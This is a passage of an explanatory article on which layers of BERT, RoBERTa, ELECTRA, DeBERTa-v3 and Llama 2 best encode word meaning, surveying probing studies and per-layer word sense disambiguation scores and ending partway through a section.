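# Which layers of BERT-style models best encode word meaning, and why the last layer is not always the best choice

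## What a BERT-style model computes for each word, and what is meant by word meaning

BERT (Bidirectional Encoder Representations from Transformers) is a language model that Google researchers released in October 2018. It takes in a passage of text and returns a vector, or list of numbers, for each word or piece of a word. Each layer of the model produces a new version of this vector. Counting the vector that enters the first layer, there are thirteen versions in the smaller model and twenty-five in the larger. RoBERTa, which Facebook released in 2019, and other related models share this design. Many people use only the last layer's vector to represent a word's meaning. Another layer's vector is sometimes better, and how much better depends on what they mean by "meaning".

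### One word on its way through the layers

The sentences "The boat reached the bank" and "The money reached the bank" differ in one word, and that word determines whether "bank" means a strip of land or a financial institution.

The model first splits the text into tokens from a fixed vocabulary. *BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) uses a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens. Common words such as "bank" are single tokens, while rarer ones break into pieces, so "flightless" becomes "flight" plus "less". Each example sentence comes to eight tokens, including the full stop and the special markers that the model puts at the start and end of its input.

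For each token, the model then looks up a learned vector for the vocabulary item. It adds a vector for the token's position and another for whether the token belongs to the first or second passage of the input. The sum is layer 0, the input embedding, which has 768 numbers in BERT-base and 1,024 in BERT-large. In the two example sentences, "bank" is the same vocabulary item in the same position, so its two layer 0 vectors are identical. Any difference between them in later layers must come from "boat" or "money".

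It comes in through self-attention, the central operation of the transformer, an architecture that Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, designed for machine translation. From each token's current vector the layer computes three shorter ones, a query, a key and a value. To update "bank", it takes the dot product of the query for "bank" with the key of every token in the sentence, including "bank" itself, and divides each result by the square root of the key's length. A softmax function turns these scores into positive weights that add up to 1, and the output is the average of all the value vectors under those weights. For all tokens at once:

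Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

where Q, K and V stack the queries, keys and values, and d is the length of a key. If "boat" happened to receive a weight of 0.7, the output for "bank" would consist mostly of the value vector of "boat". BERT-base runs twelve of these computations, or heads, side by side in each layer, every one with its own learned projections, and BERT-large runs sixteen. Attention in BERT also runs in both directions. In GPT-style models each token can draw only on what stands to its left, which would be no help with "The bank flooded when the river rose", where the clue comes afterwards.

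After attention, a small feed-forward network processes each position's vector separately, so it can't move information between words and can only transform what attention has already brought in. In BERT-base, it expands the vector from 768 numbers to 3,072 and then compresses it back to 768.

Neither step replaces the vector it works on. Vaswani and colleagues had each step add its output to its input and then normalise the sum, that is, shift and rescale its numbers to a standard range:

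new vector = LayerNorm(x + Step(x))

Each layer modifies the vector for "bank" that it receives from the layer below, so the layer 7 vector is the layer 6 vector with two additions and some rescaling.

Layer 0 is the input embedding, layer 1 is the output of the first transformer block, and the last layer is 12 in base models and 24 in large ones. Some papers count backwards from the last layer, so their layer −1 is layer 12 or 24 and their layer −4 is layer 9 or 21. If the tokeniser splits a word, the word has one vector per piece at each layer, and researchers use either the first piece's vector or the average of all the pieces' vectors.

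### Training by filling gaps

This arithmetic has nothing to do with meaning until training has set the weights. BERT's main training task is masked language modelling, which hides or alters some of the words in a text and has the model predict the originals from the context.

The predictions come from the prediction head, a small network above the last layer. *Masked Language Models*, a textbook chapter by Jurafsky and Martin (2026), describes its core operation. The head multiplies the last-layer vector by the transposed embedding matrix, the same table that supplies the vocabulary vectors for layer 0. A softmax then turns the resulting scores into a probability for each vocabulary item. The loss for one token is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave the correct word. The loss is about 0.7 at p = 0.5 and about 4.6 at p = 0.01.

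Because the same table serves at both ends, the score for "bank" is in essence the dot product of the last-layer vector with the input vector for "bank". Training therefore pulls the last-layer vector towards a vocabulary item. And the vocabulary has only one "bank". Levine, Lenz and colleagues (2019), in *SenseBERT*, put the difficulty well when they called the word form a surrogate for the meaning underneath. The right answer is "bank" in both example sentences, and nothing in the training data marks which bank it is. If the model's vectors separate the two all the same, they do so because the separation helps with predicting words. (Levine and colleagues responded by training a variant of BERT to predict broad categories of meaning alongside the words.)

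Devlin and colleagues chose 15% of the tokens in the training text at random for BERT to predict. They replaced 80% of these (12% of all tokens) with a special mask token, so "my dog is hairy" became "my dog is [MASK]". They replaced another 10% (1.5% of all tokens) with a random word, as in "my dog is apple", and left the remaining 10% (also 1.5%) unchanged. All the chosen tokens count towards the loss, including the unchanged ones, while the other 85% of the text serves only as context.

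The chosen tokens are not all masked because the mask token never occurs in ordinary use, and a model that had made predictions only at masks might produce poor vectors everywhere else. Under the mixed rule, nothing marks which visible words are genuine, so the model has to keep a context-based representation of every token. Devlin and colleagues tested this on named entity recognition, which means marking the names of people, places and organisations. When they used the model's vectors without adjusting its weights, the score fell from 94.9 with the mixed rule to 94.0 with masks only. When they retrained the whole model for the task, the drop was smaller, from 95.4 to 94.9. Both differences are modest but in the expected direction.

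When someone feeds in "The boat reached the bank." and collects the vector for "bank", the word is visible to the model, not masked. During training, when the loss was computed on a visible word, that word was the original one only about half the time. The last-layer vector of a visible word is therefore still the basis for predicting which word belongs there, with the word itself as strong but not conclusive evidence.

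BERT had a second training task, next sentence prediction, in which it had to classify whether two passages followed each other in the original text. Liu, Ott and colleagues (2019), in *RoBERTa*, dropped that task and found that results on standard language benchmarks held steady or improved slightly. They kept the layer stack and the masked objective and changed most of what surrounds them:

| | BERT | RoBERTa |
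|---|---|---|
| Training text | 16 GB | 160 GB |
| Sequences per batch | 256 | about 8,000 |
| Training steps | 1,000,000 | up to 500,000 |
| Masking | ten fixed patterns per passage | a new pattern each time |
| Next sentence prediction | yes | no |
| Vocabulary | 30,000 tokens | 50,000 tokens |

The new masking scheme alone made little difference. On the inference benchmark MNLI, BERT-large scored 86.6. RoBERTa scored 89.0 when trained on the original 16 GB of text, and ten times as much data and longer training raised its score to 90.2. Layers 12 and 24 occupy the same positions in both models, so any difference in where the models encode word meaning must come from the training or the tokens. Liu and colleagues changed so much of the training at once that it will be hard to tell which part is responsible.

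### Word forms, single uses and dictionary senses

The meaning of "bank" can refer to the word form across all its uses, or to one use in one sentence. Older methods such as word2vec and GloVe addressed only the first. They learned a static embedding, a single vector for each word form, from the words that appear near it. These methods are based on the idea that words occurring in the same contexts tend to have similar meanings. Linguists such as J. R. Firth and Zellig Harris developed this idea, known as the distributional hypothesis, in the mid-twentieth century. Because each word form has only one vector, the vector for "bank" mixes its river and financial senses. *LMMS Reloaded* (Loureiro, Jorge and Camacho-Collados, 2021) calls this problem the "meaning conflation deficiency".

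From layer 1 upwards, BERT's vectors depend on context, so each occurrence of "bank" has its own vector. These vectors suit questions about a single use of a word but are harder to use for questions about the word form, such as how close "car" is to "automobile" in general, because each word no longer has one vector to compare. *A Primer in BERTology* (Rogers, Kovaleva and Rumshisky, 2020), a survey of about 150 studies of BERT, reports that researchers have worked around this by averaging a word's vectors over many sentences or by placing the word in a nearly empty sentence such as "This is a ...".

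Scoring a layer on individual uses of a word requires a right answer for each use, and in English that answer usually comes from WordNet, a lexical database from Princeton University. Its unit is the synset, a set of words that can express the same concept. Each synset has a gloss, a short dictionary-style definition. A word sense is the pairing of a word with one of its synsets. Version 3.0 has 117,659 synsets and 206,949 senses. Word sense disambiguation is the task of choosing the right sense of a word in a sentence from the senses WordNet lists for it.

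*Word Senses and WordNet* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) lists eight senses of the noun "bass". Three concern fish. The others are the lowest part of the musical range, the lowest part in polyphonic music, the lowest male voice, a man who sings with that voice, and the lowest member of a family of instruments. Some of these senses are very different, but others are so close that a reader might not notice the difference, such as the voice and the singer, or the flesh of the sea bass and the living animal.

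Lexicographers decide where one sense of a word ends and the next begins. In a test that Jurafsky and Martin describe, "Does Air France serve breakfast and Philadelphia?" sounds wrong, which suggests that "serve" has two senses there. But dictionaries often draw finer distinctions than such a test would support, because they are meant to help people learn words. Vectors have no built-in boundaries between senses. When a layer fails to separate two neighbouring senses of "bass", part of the reason may be that the dictionary divides the word too finely.

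Supersenses are a coarser alternative. WordNet's builders sorted its synsets into 45 working files, which have become a standard set of broad semantic categories. WordNet's *lexnames* manual page lists 26 for nouns, 15 for verbs, 3 for adjectives and 1 for adverbs. (Jurafsky and Martin count only 2 for adjectives.) "Mouse" the rodent belongs to noun.animal and "mouse" the computer device to noun.artifact. "Bass" can fall under noun.food, noun.animal, noun.artifact or noun.person, among others. Verbs of walking, flying and swimming go under verb.motion, and verbs of raining and thundering under verb.weather. The adjective and adverb files have grammatical labels, such as "all adverbs" and "participial adjectives", so only the 41 noun and verb categories indicate something about meaning.

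### Two ways to read a layer

One way to interpret a vector of 768 numbers is to see which other vectors lie near it. The usual measure is cosine similarity, the dot product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 when the vectors point in the same direction, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. Length doesn't affect it, so (3, 4) and (6, 8) have a similarity of 1. To disambiguate "bank", a researcher collects sentences in which people have already labelled its sense, takes the vector of "bank" from each at one layer, such as layer 9, and averages the vectors for each sense into a centroid. A new occurrence gets the sense whose centroid is closest. Repeating this at every layer and counting the correct answers gives a ranking of the layers. Loureiro and colleagues note that this method, although simple, clearly beat earlier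 systems trained specifically for disambiguation when it was applied to BERT in 2019.

The other way is to train a probe, a small classifier or regression that takes the vectors of one layer as input while the model stays frozen. A linear probe for supersenses has one row of weights for each of the 45 categories. It scores each category by taking the dot product of its row with the word's vector, then predicts the category with the highest score. For BERT-base, the probe learns 45 × 768, or 34,560, weights from labelled examples, and the researcher then tests it on sentences it was not trained on. A probe can learn to rely on the few directions in the vector that matter for its task and ignore the rest, whereas cosine similarity uses the whole vector unchanged. The two methods can therefore rank the same layers differently, and each has flaws that can shift the result.

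### Why the last layer became the default

The prediction head uses the last layer's vector, so that vector looks like the model's finished representation of the word, and the last layer was the natural place to attach anything new. Devlin and colleagues meant BERT chiefly for fine-tuning, which adds a classifier on top of the last layer and retrains the entire model on the task at hand. The choice of layer hardly matters then, because retraining reshapes the last layer to suit the task. The habit of using the last layer later spread to people who collect the model's vectors without retraining it. By 2020, as Rogers and colleagues observe, "embedding" in studies of BERT typically meant the output of the final layer.

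The original BERT paper already gave reason to doubt that the last layer is always best. Besides fine-tuning, Devlin and colleagues tested frozen vectors from BERT-base on named entity recognition. Layer 0 scored 91.0, layer 11 scored 95.6 and layer 12, the last, scored 94.9. Concatenating layers 9 to 12 gave 96.1, close to the fine-tuned model's 96.4. Layer 11's lead over layer 12 is small, though it is an average over five runs. Named entity recognition is also not a test of word meaning, and the vectors went through a further two-layer network that could mix in context of its own.

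The last layer is not always the best choice, plausibly because it is the most closely fitted to the training task of predicting a vocabulary item. Some evidence suggests that the upper layers partly rebuild the word's identity to make that prediction. Rogers and colleagues give the same explanation for why the middle layers transferred best to other tasks in studies up to 2020. Many of those tasks were about grammar, so the pattern may not hold for meaning.

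One layer is better than another for a particular question if the same method, applied to the same words in the same frozen model, gets more right answers from that layer's vectors. Higher layers don't add information about the sentence, because the layer 0 vectors of all the tokens together determine every vector above them. But layers differ in how much information about the sentence has reached the position of "bank", and in how easily a simple method can extract it. The question might be whether "bank" means the river kind in this sentence, or whether "bank" is closer to "shore" than to "loan", and the best layer for one may well be mediocre for the other.

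## How a word's vector changes from the first layer to the last

In BERT-base, layer 7 uses the layer 6 vector for "bank" to build its own vector for "bank" and, through attention, the vectors for the other words in the sentence. The layer 12 vector has no layer above it, so during training it is used only by the prediction head, to predict the right token. In *The Bottom-up Evolution of Representations in the Transformer*, Voita, Sennrich and Titov (2019) base their account of how vectors change with depth on these uses. Their account is a common explanation for why the last layer can be a poor source of word meaning. It rests partly on reasoning and partly on measurements, which don't all agree.

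### What the training loss leaves free

A last-layer vector affects the loss only through the scores that the prediction head computes from it. If the model assigns "bank" a high probability in both "The boat reached the bank" and "The money reached the bank", the loss is low for both, whether or not the word's two last-layer vectors differ.

BERT's masking rule does leave a slight incentive to keep them apart, because it swaps in a random word as often as it leaves a chosen word unchanged. Suppose the context alone gives "bank" a probability p, and the vocabulary has V items. When "bank" is visible at a chosen position, the chance that it is the original word is about

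p / (p + 1/V)

With V = 30,000 and p = 0.01, an ideal model would give "bank" a probability of 99.7%, leaving only 0.3% for words such as "shore" or "lender", which depend on the sense of "bank". At masked positions, however, the whole prediction comes from the context. The same weights process masked and visible words, so some of the sense distinction probably carries over to the visible ones.

In lower layers, distinguishing a word's senses can still help the model predict other words in the sentence. In "She rowed to the bank and tied up the [MASK]", a layer 6 vector for "bank" that already reflects the river sense could help the model predict "boat". The layer 12 vector can't help in this way, because there is no later layer to pass its information to [MASK].

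So the loss allows sense distinctions to fade in the last layer but doesn't require it. This is a deduction from the architecture and the loss function, and it doesn't establish whether the distinctions fade in trained models.

### One network, three training tasks

Voita and colleagues trained a six-layer network on three tasks: translation, predicting the next word from the words to its left, and masked language modelling. They kept the architecture, training sentences and starting weights the same across tasks, so any difference between the resulting vectors must come from the task. For translation they studied the encoder, the half of the network that processes the source sentence, whose top layer predicts nothing directly. The patterns they found held across two language pairs, several amounts of data and different random starting weights.

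They first estimated how much a vector reveals about the word it belongs to. They took 5 million occurrences of the 1,000 most frequent tokens and sorted each layer's vectors into 10,000 clusters. Then they computed the mutual information between the word W and the cluster label C:

I(W; C) = Σ p(w, c) log [p(w, c) / (p(w) p(c))]

If there are only two words and they are equally common, this equals 1 bit when every cluster contains just one of them, because the cluster label then identifies the word. It equals 0 when every cluster contains both words in equal numbers.

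Information about the current word fell layer by layer in the next-word model and more gently in the translation model. In the masked model, it fell at first and then recovered in the top two layers, even though every input word was visible and unaltered. Voita and colleagues called the fall context encoding and the recovery token reconstruction.

A layer can appear to recover information about a word's identity that the layer below it had lost. The paper points out that attention can bring this information back from the other words in the sentence. But the information may never have been lost. Clustering responds mainly to the largest differences between vectors, so it might miss a word's identity that persists in less prominent directions and becomes prominent again only near the top. The estimate can't distinguish these two cases.

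A second test used only positions where training had swapped in a random word, such as "apple" for "hairy" in "my dog is apple". At higher layers, the vectors at these positions held less information about the input word and more about the correct word. This is the paper's most direct evidence that vectors in the upper layers of a masked model move towards the prediction, because the word to be predicted differs from the input word.

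Voita and colleagues acknowledge that mutual information is hard to estimate for vectors with hundreds of dimensions, so they also used canonical correlation analysis as a check. This method takes two sets of vectors for the same tokens, for example from layers 3 and 4. It finds pairs of directions, one in each set, along which the tokens' values correlate most strongly, and summarises those correlations in a single score. A score of 0 means no correlation, and 1 means that one set is a linear transformation of the other, so two layers that hold the same information in different coordinates count as alike.

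By this measure, the training task made a much larger difference than the random starting weights. In the translation model, each layer changed the vectors less than the one before. The masked language model showed no such steady decline, which fits the idea of two phases. But the method can't show what the changes consist of, only how large they are.

Voita and colleagues took vectors for 1,000 occurrences each of 100 words, added vectors of words that a model might confuse with them, and counted how often a vector's nearest neighbours belonged to the same word. The resulting curve closely resembled the one for mutual information. They also counted how often the neighbours shared the same adjacent words. In the masked model, this share rose until layer 2 and then fell. The neighbours' agreement in grammatical category also declined in the higher layers.

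These tests show that some details of the context fade near the top of a masked model. None of them involved word senses, so it is an inference that sense distinctions fade too.

### Does BERT rebuild the word?

The masked model in that study had half as many layers as BERT-base and was trained on text from translation corpora. Several studies confirm that a word's identity becomes harder to extract in deeper layers of BERT itself, but the evidence that it becomes easier again in the top layers is much weaker.

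Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *On Identifiability in Transformers*, trained a mapping from each layer of BERT-base back to the input vectors, then checked whether the nearest input vector in the same sentence was the right one. Most words could still be identified, but accuracy fell gradually with depth. The test was easy because there were only 58 tokens to choose from on average. A layer could lose the distinction between "is" and "was" without lowering the score if the sentence contained only one of them. A separate analysis of gradients found that the word's own input contributed less with every layer, though it usually remained the largest contributor.

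Kao, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *BERT's output layer recognizes all hidden layers?*, applied BERT's own prediction head to each layer without training a new classifier, using sentences with nothing masked. Although the head had been trained only on the last layer, in most of the models they tried it identified over 80% of the words correctly from the intermediate layers. BERT-large did worse, especially in its early layers. For a film review that mentioned a "bittersweet" mix of elements, the head reproduced the sentence exactly from layers 8 and 9, but from layer 12 it replaced the "bitter" in "bittersweet" with "sad". One sentence is weak evidence, but this is the kind of change one would expect if the vector had moved from the word on the page towards words that might fit there.

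More recently, Li and Subramani (2025), in *Model Internal Sleuthing*, trained linear probes to predict each word's dictionary form, such as "walk" for "walked". In BERT-base, accuracy fell from 0.86 at layer 0 to 0.67 at layer 6 and 0.51 at layer 12. For comparison, they trained the same kind of probe to predict a random label assigned to each word form. It scored only about 0.1 lower at layers 0 and 12, which suggests that the main probe mostly recognised word forms and learned little about which forms belong together. This matters little for tracing a word's identity, since both probes have to recognise the word and both became less accurate with depth.

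The last layer may still encode the word's identity despite its low score. Rare words caused many of the errors, and a probe has few training examples of each. Using BERT's own head, which had far more training, Kao and colleagues could reconstruct their sentences fairly well from every layer above the input.

There is good evidence that BERT-base's vectors lose information about a word's identity, but no clear evidence that they later recover it, as Voita and colleagues found in their smaller model. The argument from the loss function doesn't depend on this recovery, because the prediction head only has to predict the token from the last vector, and it can do that even if the word's identity occupies a small part of the vector.

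### The same word in different sentences

Ethayarajh (2019), in *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?*, approached the matter from the other side, by measuring how alike a word's vectors remain across sentences. The study covered BERT-base, GPT-2 and ELMo, an older model, and used words that occurred in at least five different contexts. The self-similarity of a word at one layer is the average cosine similarity between all pairs of its n occurrences:

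SelfSim(w) = 1/(n² − n) · Σⱼ Σₖ≠ⱼ cos(vⱼ, vₖ)

Self-similarity equals 1 if context has no effect on a word's vector. The raw figure can mislead because of anisotropy, the tendency of a layer's vectors to point in similar directions. If a word's self-similarity is 0.95 but two random words at that layer have an average similarity of 0.99, the word's vectors in different contexts are less alike than the vectors of random words. Ethayarajh therefore subtracted the average similarity of random words at the same layer from each word's self-similarity.

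After this correction, self-similarity in BERT was lower on average in higher layers. By this measure, too, there is no sign that a word's vectors become more similar again in the top layers.

"The", "of" and "to" were among the words with the lowest self-similarity, although they are not known for having many distinct meanings. Ethayarajh concluded that the variety of a word's contexts affects the spread of its vectors more than the number of its senses does. So if the vectors for "bank" lie far apart at layer 12, the distance may reflect the difference between rivers and money, or it may reflect differences in the sentences' topic or grammar.

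The best-known number in the paper is that a static embedding explains less than 5% of the variance in a word's vectors, on average, at any layer. Ethayarajh collected a word's vectors in a matrix with singular values σ₁, σ₂ and so on, and defined the share that one direction can explain as

σ₁² / Σ σᵢ²

Ethayarajh meant this as an upper limit on how well a single vector could replace all the contextual ones, but the reported number doesn't seem to match the formula. ELMo's input layer gives a word the same vector in every sentence, so the formula should return 100% there. Ethayarajh reports an average below 5% for all layers of ELMo, even before correcting for anisotropy. Most likely, the calculation measured spread around the word's average vector. If so, the 5% figure shows that this spread has no single dominant direction, not that the average vector is a poor summary of the word.

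Single vectors did rather well in the same paper. Ethayarajh turned the main direction of each word's vectors into a static embedding and tested it on nine benchmarks of similarity, analogy and categorisation. On SimLex-999, which compares word pairs with human similarity ratings, BERT's layers 1 and 2 scored 0.315 and 0.320, layers 11 and 12 scored 0.221 and 0.233, and GloVe scored 0.194. So general information about a word form is easier to extract from the lower layers. Layer 12 did slightly better than layer 11 on seven of the nine benchmarks. This might be weak evidence of rebuilding, but layer 12 is also much less anisotropic than layer 11, which could produce the same effect.

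### Last layers trained for other predictions

If the training task shapes the last layer, a different task should produce a different last layer. ELECTRA and DeBERTa-v3, which are trained with two networks, are one test of this. The generator fills in masked positions with plausible words, and the discriminator labels every token as original or replaced. Users normally keep the discriminator, and because it only makes this yes-or-no decision, its last vector for a token doesn't need to identify the word.

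In *Are ELECTRA's Sentence Embeddings Beyond Repair?*, Rep, Dukić and Šnajder (2024) cut models off at each layer, fine-tuned the remaining layers and measured how well the models' similarity scores for sentence pairs matched human ratings. BERT-base did best with all twelve layers, reaching a correlation of 0.83. ELECTRA's discriminator reached about 0.78 at layer 9 but dropped to about 0.67 at layer 12. DeBERTa-v3 showed a similar fall.

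ELECTRA's generator is a good comparison because it is trained on masked language modelling. It reached 0.83 at layer 12, with no drop. Rep and colleagues also tested models with random weights, and these all behaved alike, which suggests that neither the architecture nor the tokeniser causes the drop. Training the discriminator further on masked language modelling reduced its drop. This is stronger evidence than comparing finished models, because the experiment changed the training objective and measured the effect. The results are for fine-tuned sentence vectors, though, so how well these models separate word senses must be measured separately.

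The other test uses left-to-right models. When a GPT-style model processes "bank", the last-layer vector at that position has to predict the next word, so it can be expected to preserve less of the meaning of "bank" itself. Liu, Kong and colleagues (2024), in *Fantastic Semantics and Where to Find Them*, examined this in Llama 2, which has 32 layers. They used the Word-in-Context benchmark, where the task is to decide whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. They answered "same" if the cosine similarity of the word's two vectors exceeded a threshold. They set this threshold for each layer on 638 development pairs, then tested it on 1,400 others. Guessing gives 50% accuracy, and humans score 80%.

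Llama 2 is at a disadvantage here because a word's vector can't include information from the words after it. To address this, Liu and colleagues entered each sentence twice and took the word's vector from the second copy. They also tried a prompt that asks for the word's meaning in one word, and took the vector at the prompt's final colon, where the answer would come next.

| Model and input | Best layer | Accuracy (%) |
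|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, sentence once | 11 of 32 | 63.6 |
| Llama 2, sentence twice | 8 of 32 | 68.1 |
| Llama 2, prompt for the meaning | 21 of 32 | 72.7 |
| BERT-large | 22 of 24 | 71.0 |

These scores are corrected for anisotropy. Without the correction, all four were lower and the best layers were 6, 9, 28 and 23. With 1,400 pairs, a score near 70% has a standard error of about 1.2 percentage points, so the exact best layers are uncertain. But it is clear enough that, at the word's own position, Llama 2 did best in the lower third of the network and then got worse, while BERT-large did best near the top.

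Liu and colleagues also tested the vector of the token just before the target word in the second copy. Its accuracy rose with depth, as one would expect if the upper layers were forming a prediction of the target. In Llama 2, a word's meaning seems to fade at the word's own position and build up at the position before it, where the model predicts the word. In BERT both happen at the same position, which may be why its last layers lose comparatively little.

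### Newer models

Li and Subramani probed 25 models. The table shows how accurately a linear probe predicted a word's dictionary form in some of the English models, from the input embedding to the last layer.

| Model | Layer 0 | 25% of depth | 50% | 75% | Last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 0.86 | 0.77 | 0.67 | 0.56 | 0.51 |
| BERT-large | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.59 | 0.53 |
| DeBERTa-v3-large | 0.91 | 0.81 | 0.67 | 0.48 | 0.31 |
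| GPT-2 Small | 0.84 | 0.74 | 0.67 | 0.62 | 0.53 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.69 | 0.79 | 0.73 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.81 | 0.78 |

DeBERTa-v3-large ends lower than any other model tested in English, as a yes-or-no objective would suggest. GPT-2 declines steadily, like the next-word model of Voita and colleagues. Gemma 2 and Qwen2.5 are also left-to-right models, but the word's identity becomes easier to extract again in their upper half, before a small final drop.

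Rizwan, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models*, found the same dip and partial recovery in Llama 3.2, Gemma 3 and two models built to produce text embeddings. Voita and colleagues had seen a recovery only in their masked model and attributed it to the masked objective. If models trained without that objective also show a recovery, the objective can't be the whole cause. There is no agreed explanation yet for the recovery in the newer models.

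Rizwan and colleagues also tested whether the vectors of whole texts follow meaning or wording. Each test item had a sentence, a paraphrase, and a distractor that shared most of the sentence's words but meant something else. A layer passed if the sentence and its paraphrase were closer to each other than either was to the distractor. Shared wording caused errors at every depth. The later layers did better, but even the embedding models struggled when the distractor changed only an attribute or a relation. On many standard tasks, performance dipped around the middle of the network, and the best scores usually came from the last few layers, though not always the very last. The middle layers are therefore a poor default for these models, at least for sentence vectors. This doesn't necessarily conflict with the Llama 2 result, which concerned a single word at its own position.

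In *Layer-wise Representation Dynamics*, Jiang, Yang and Tam (2026) tracked how the main directions of variation in text vectors change across the layers of 31 models, and found where the path of those directions bends most sharply. The sharpest bend came at 56% of the depth on average in BERT-style embedding models, compared with 78% in general left-to-right models and 89% in embedding models built from them. Jiang and colleagues consider this consistent with earlier findings that BERT-style models do most of their processing in the middle layers. But the BERT-style embedding models had been trained further to produce good text vectors, so their last layer is no longer shaped only by masked prediction.

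The same caution applies to any fine-tuned BERT. Kao and colleagues found that fine-tuning affected only the last few layers. *Probing the Embedding Space of Transformers via Minimal Token Perturbations* (2025) reports that in a fine-tuned twelve-layer BERT, replacing a single token with a close substitute changed the sentence's vectors more at each successive layer, except at the last, where the difference shrank. The paper attributes this to fine-tuning, which adapts the last layer to the classifier above it. Layer 12 of such a model gives vectors shaped by that classifier's labels, and results for the original BERT's last layer may not apply to them.

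## Telling apart the senses of one word

The training loss allows distinctions between a word's senses to weaken in the last layer. In tests on sentences with labelled senses, these distinctions weaken slightly in BERT, somewhat more in RoBERTa and greatly in DeBERTa-v3. An earlier layer separates senses better than the last in all three models, but in the twelve-layer BERT the best layer leads by less than two percentage points.

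### Picking the nearest centroid

Most of this evidence comes from nearest-centroid disambiguation, the method that gives each new use of a word the sense with the closest centroid. If N labelled uses of a sense s have the vectors e₁, e₂, ..., e_N at one layer, the centroid is:

c_s = (1/N) Σᵢ eᵢ

A new occurrence with vector e gets the sense whose centroid has the highest cosine similarity with e:

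predicted sense = argmax over s of (c_s · e) / (‖c_s‖ ‖e‖)

Suppose a layer represented each word with two numbers. Three river uses of "bank" have the vectors (0, 2), (1, 3) and (2, 4), and three financial uses have (3, 2), (4, 1) and (5, 0). The centroids are (1, 3) for the river sense and (4, 1) for the financial sense. In a new sentence, "They moored at the bank", the vector for "bank" is (3, 4). Its cosine similarity is 15 / (√10 × 5) = 0.95 to the river centroid and 16 / (√17 × 5) = 0.78 to the financial centroid, so the method selects the river sense. Using the dot product alone would have selected the financial sense, because 16 is larger than 15. Dividing by the vectors' lengths corrects for the financial centroid being longer.

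The method compares only the senses of a single word, so anything that all uses of "bank" share affects every candidate sense in much the same way. Adding 10 to every number in the example raises the two similarities to 0.999 and 0.988, but the river sense still has the higher one. A layer can therefore be strongly anisotropic and still separate senses well.

One weakness of the method is that it doesn't account for how common each sense is. A sense with 500 examples and a sense with five each get one centroid, although the first is the better guess when the context provides little evidence of which is meant.

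### Five models, layer by layer

*How Much Do Encoder Models Know About Word Senses?* (Teglia, Tedeschi and Navigli, 2025) gives the fullest set of results for individual layers. It covers five twelve-layer models: cased BERT-base, uncased BERT-base (which converts all text to lower case), RoBERTa-base, ELECTRA's discriminator and DeBERTa-v3-base.

The labelled sentences came from SemCor and the Oxford Dictionary of English (ODE). SemCor is a collection of ordinary English texts from the 1960s in which annotators marked 226,036 words with their WordNet senses. The ODE set has about 785,000 example uses, labelled with the dictionary's own senses. Teglia and colleagues removed words with only one sense, then every sense with fewer than K examples, where K was 5 in one run and 10 in another. They built the centroids from 80% of the remaining examples and tested on the other 20%. The candidates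 for each test word were the senses with the same dictionary form and part of speech, so the verb senses of "bank" were not candidates for the noun.

These are the F1 scores on SemCor with at least ten examples per sense, on a scale from 0 to 100. The best layer for each model is in bold.

| Layer | BERT-base uncased | BERT-base cased | RoBERTa-base | ELECTRA-base | DeBERTa-v3-base |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
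| 1 | 46.07 | 41.94 | 48.70 | 48.50 | 50.31 |
| 2 | 51.36 | 51.99 | 59.88 | 60.85 | 63.18 |
| 3 | 60.18 | 60.34 | 65.25 | 62.74 | 67.83 |
| 4 | 63.09 | 63.40 | 66.89 | 66.49 | 68.89 |
| 5 | 65.95 | 65.61 | 67.98 | 68.51 | 70.58 |
| 6 | 67.70 | 67.19 | 68.76 | 68.90 | 70.95 |
| 7 | 68.08 | 68.50 | 69.16 | 69.67 | 71.22 |
| 8 | 68.77 | 68.66 | 68.99 | 69.52 | **71.53** |
| 9 | 69.08 | 69.07 | 69.63 | **69.91** | 70.42 |
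| 10 | **69.11** | 69.69 | **70.05** | 69.70 | 69.70 |
| 11 | 68.65 | **69.70** | 69.34 | 69.44 | 68.17 |
| 12 | 67.18 | 68.18 | 65.50 | 67.15 | 55.56 |

BERT-base-cased gains 27.8 points between layers 1 and 11, 26.6 of them by layer 7. The score barely changes after that, so the exact position of the peak means little. The difference between layers 10 and 11 is fewer than five words out of about 45,000, a fifth of SemCor's labelled words. Layers 8 to 11 of BERT are therefore all good choices, and layer 12 is slightly worse.

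DeBERTa-v3 ranks first among the five models in the table when they are compared by their best layers, but last by a wide margin when they are compared by their last layers. It loses 16 points after layer 8, 12.6 of them between layers 11 and 12.

On ODE the scores are much higher, but the pattern is similar:

| Model | SemCor: best minus last layer | ODE: best score (layer) | ODE: last layer | ODE: best minus last layer |
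|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base uncased | 1.93 | 89.64 (11) | 89.52 | 0.12 |
| BERT-base cased | 1.52 | 89.08 (11) | 88.55 | 0.53 |
| RoBERTa-base | 4.55 | 88.67 (11) | 87.52 | 1.15 |
| ELECTRA-base | 2.76 | 87.99 (5) | 83.48 | 4.51 |
| DeBERTa-v3-base | 15.97 | 91.40 (7) | 77.33 | 14.07 |

Lowering the minimum number of examples from ten to five shifted each model's best layer by at most one. The paper's text describes ELECTRA and DeBERTa-v3 as peaking between layers 5 and 8, but its figures show ELECTRA peaking at layer 9 on SemCor in both runs.

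Teglia and colleagues attribute the earlier peaks of ELECTRA and DeBERTa-v3 to their training task, spotting replaced words. That is probably part of the explanation, but it can't explain the size of DeBERTa-v3's drop, because ELECTRA has the same task and loses only 3 to 5 points. The two models also differ in their attention mechanism and in how the generator and discriminator share input embeddings, and no experiment here separates these causes.

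Teglia and colleagues also tested whether disambiguation needs the top layers of DeBERTa-v3. They cut the model off after layer 7, added a classifier and fine-tuned the result on SemCor and WordNet's glosses. It scored 79.5 on a standard benchmark, the same as the full twelve-layer model trained in the same way, and took about 22 hours to train instead of 38. So fine-tuning can correct the last layer's weakness, but the top five layers did not improve the score.

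### Why the dictionary examples are easier

The same models score about 20 points higher on ODE than on SemCor. Teglia and colleagues looked for the cause in the data, because if the gap came from the models, it would be hard to say how well any layer encodes senses.

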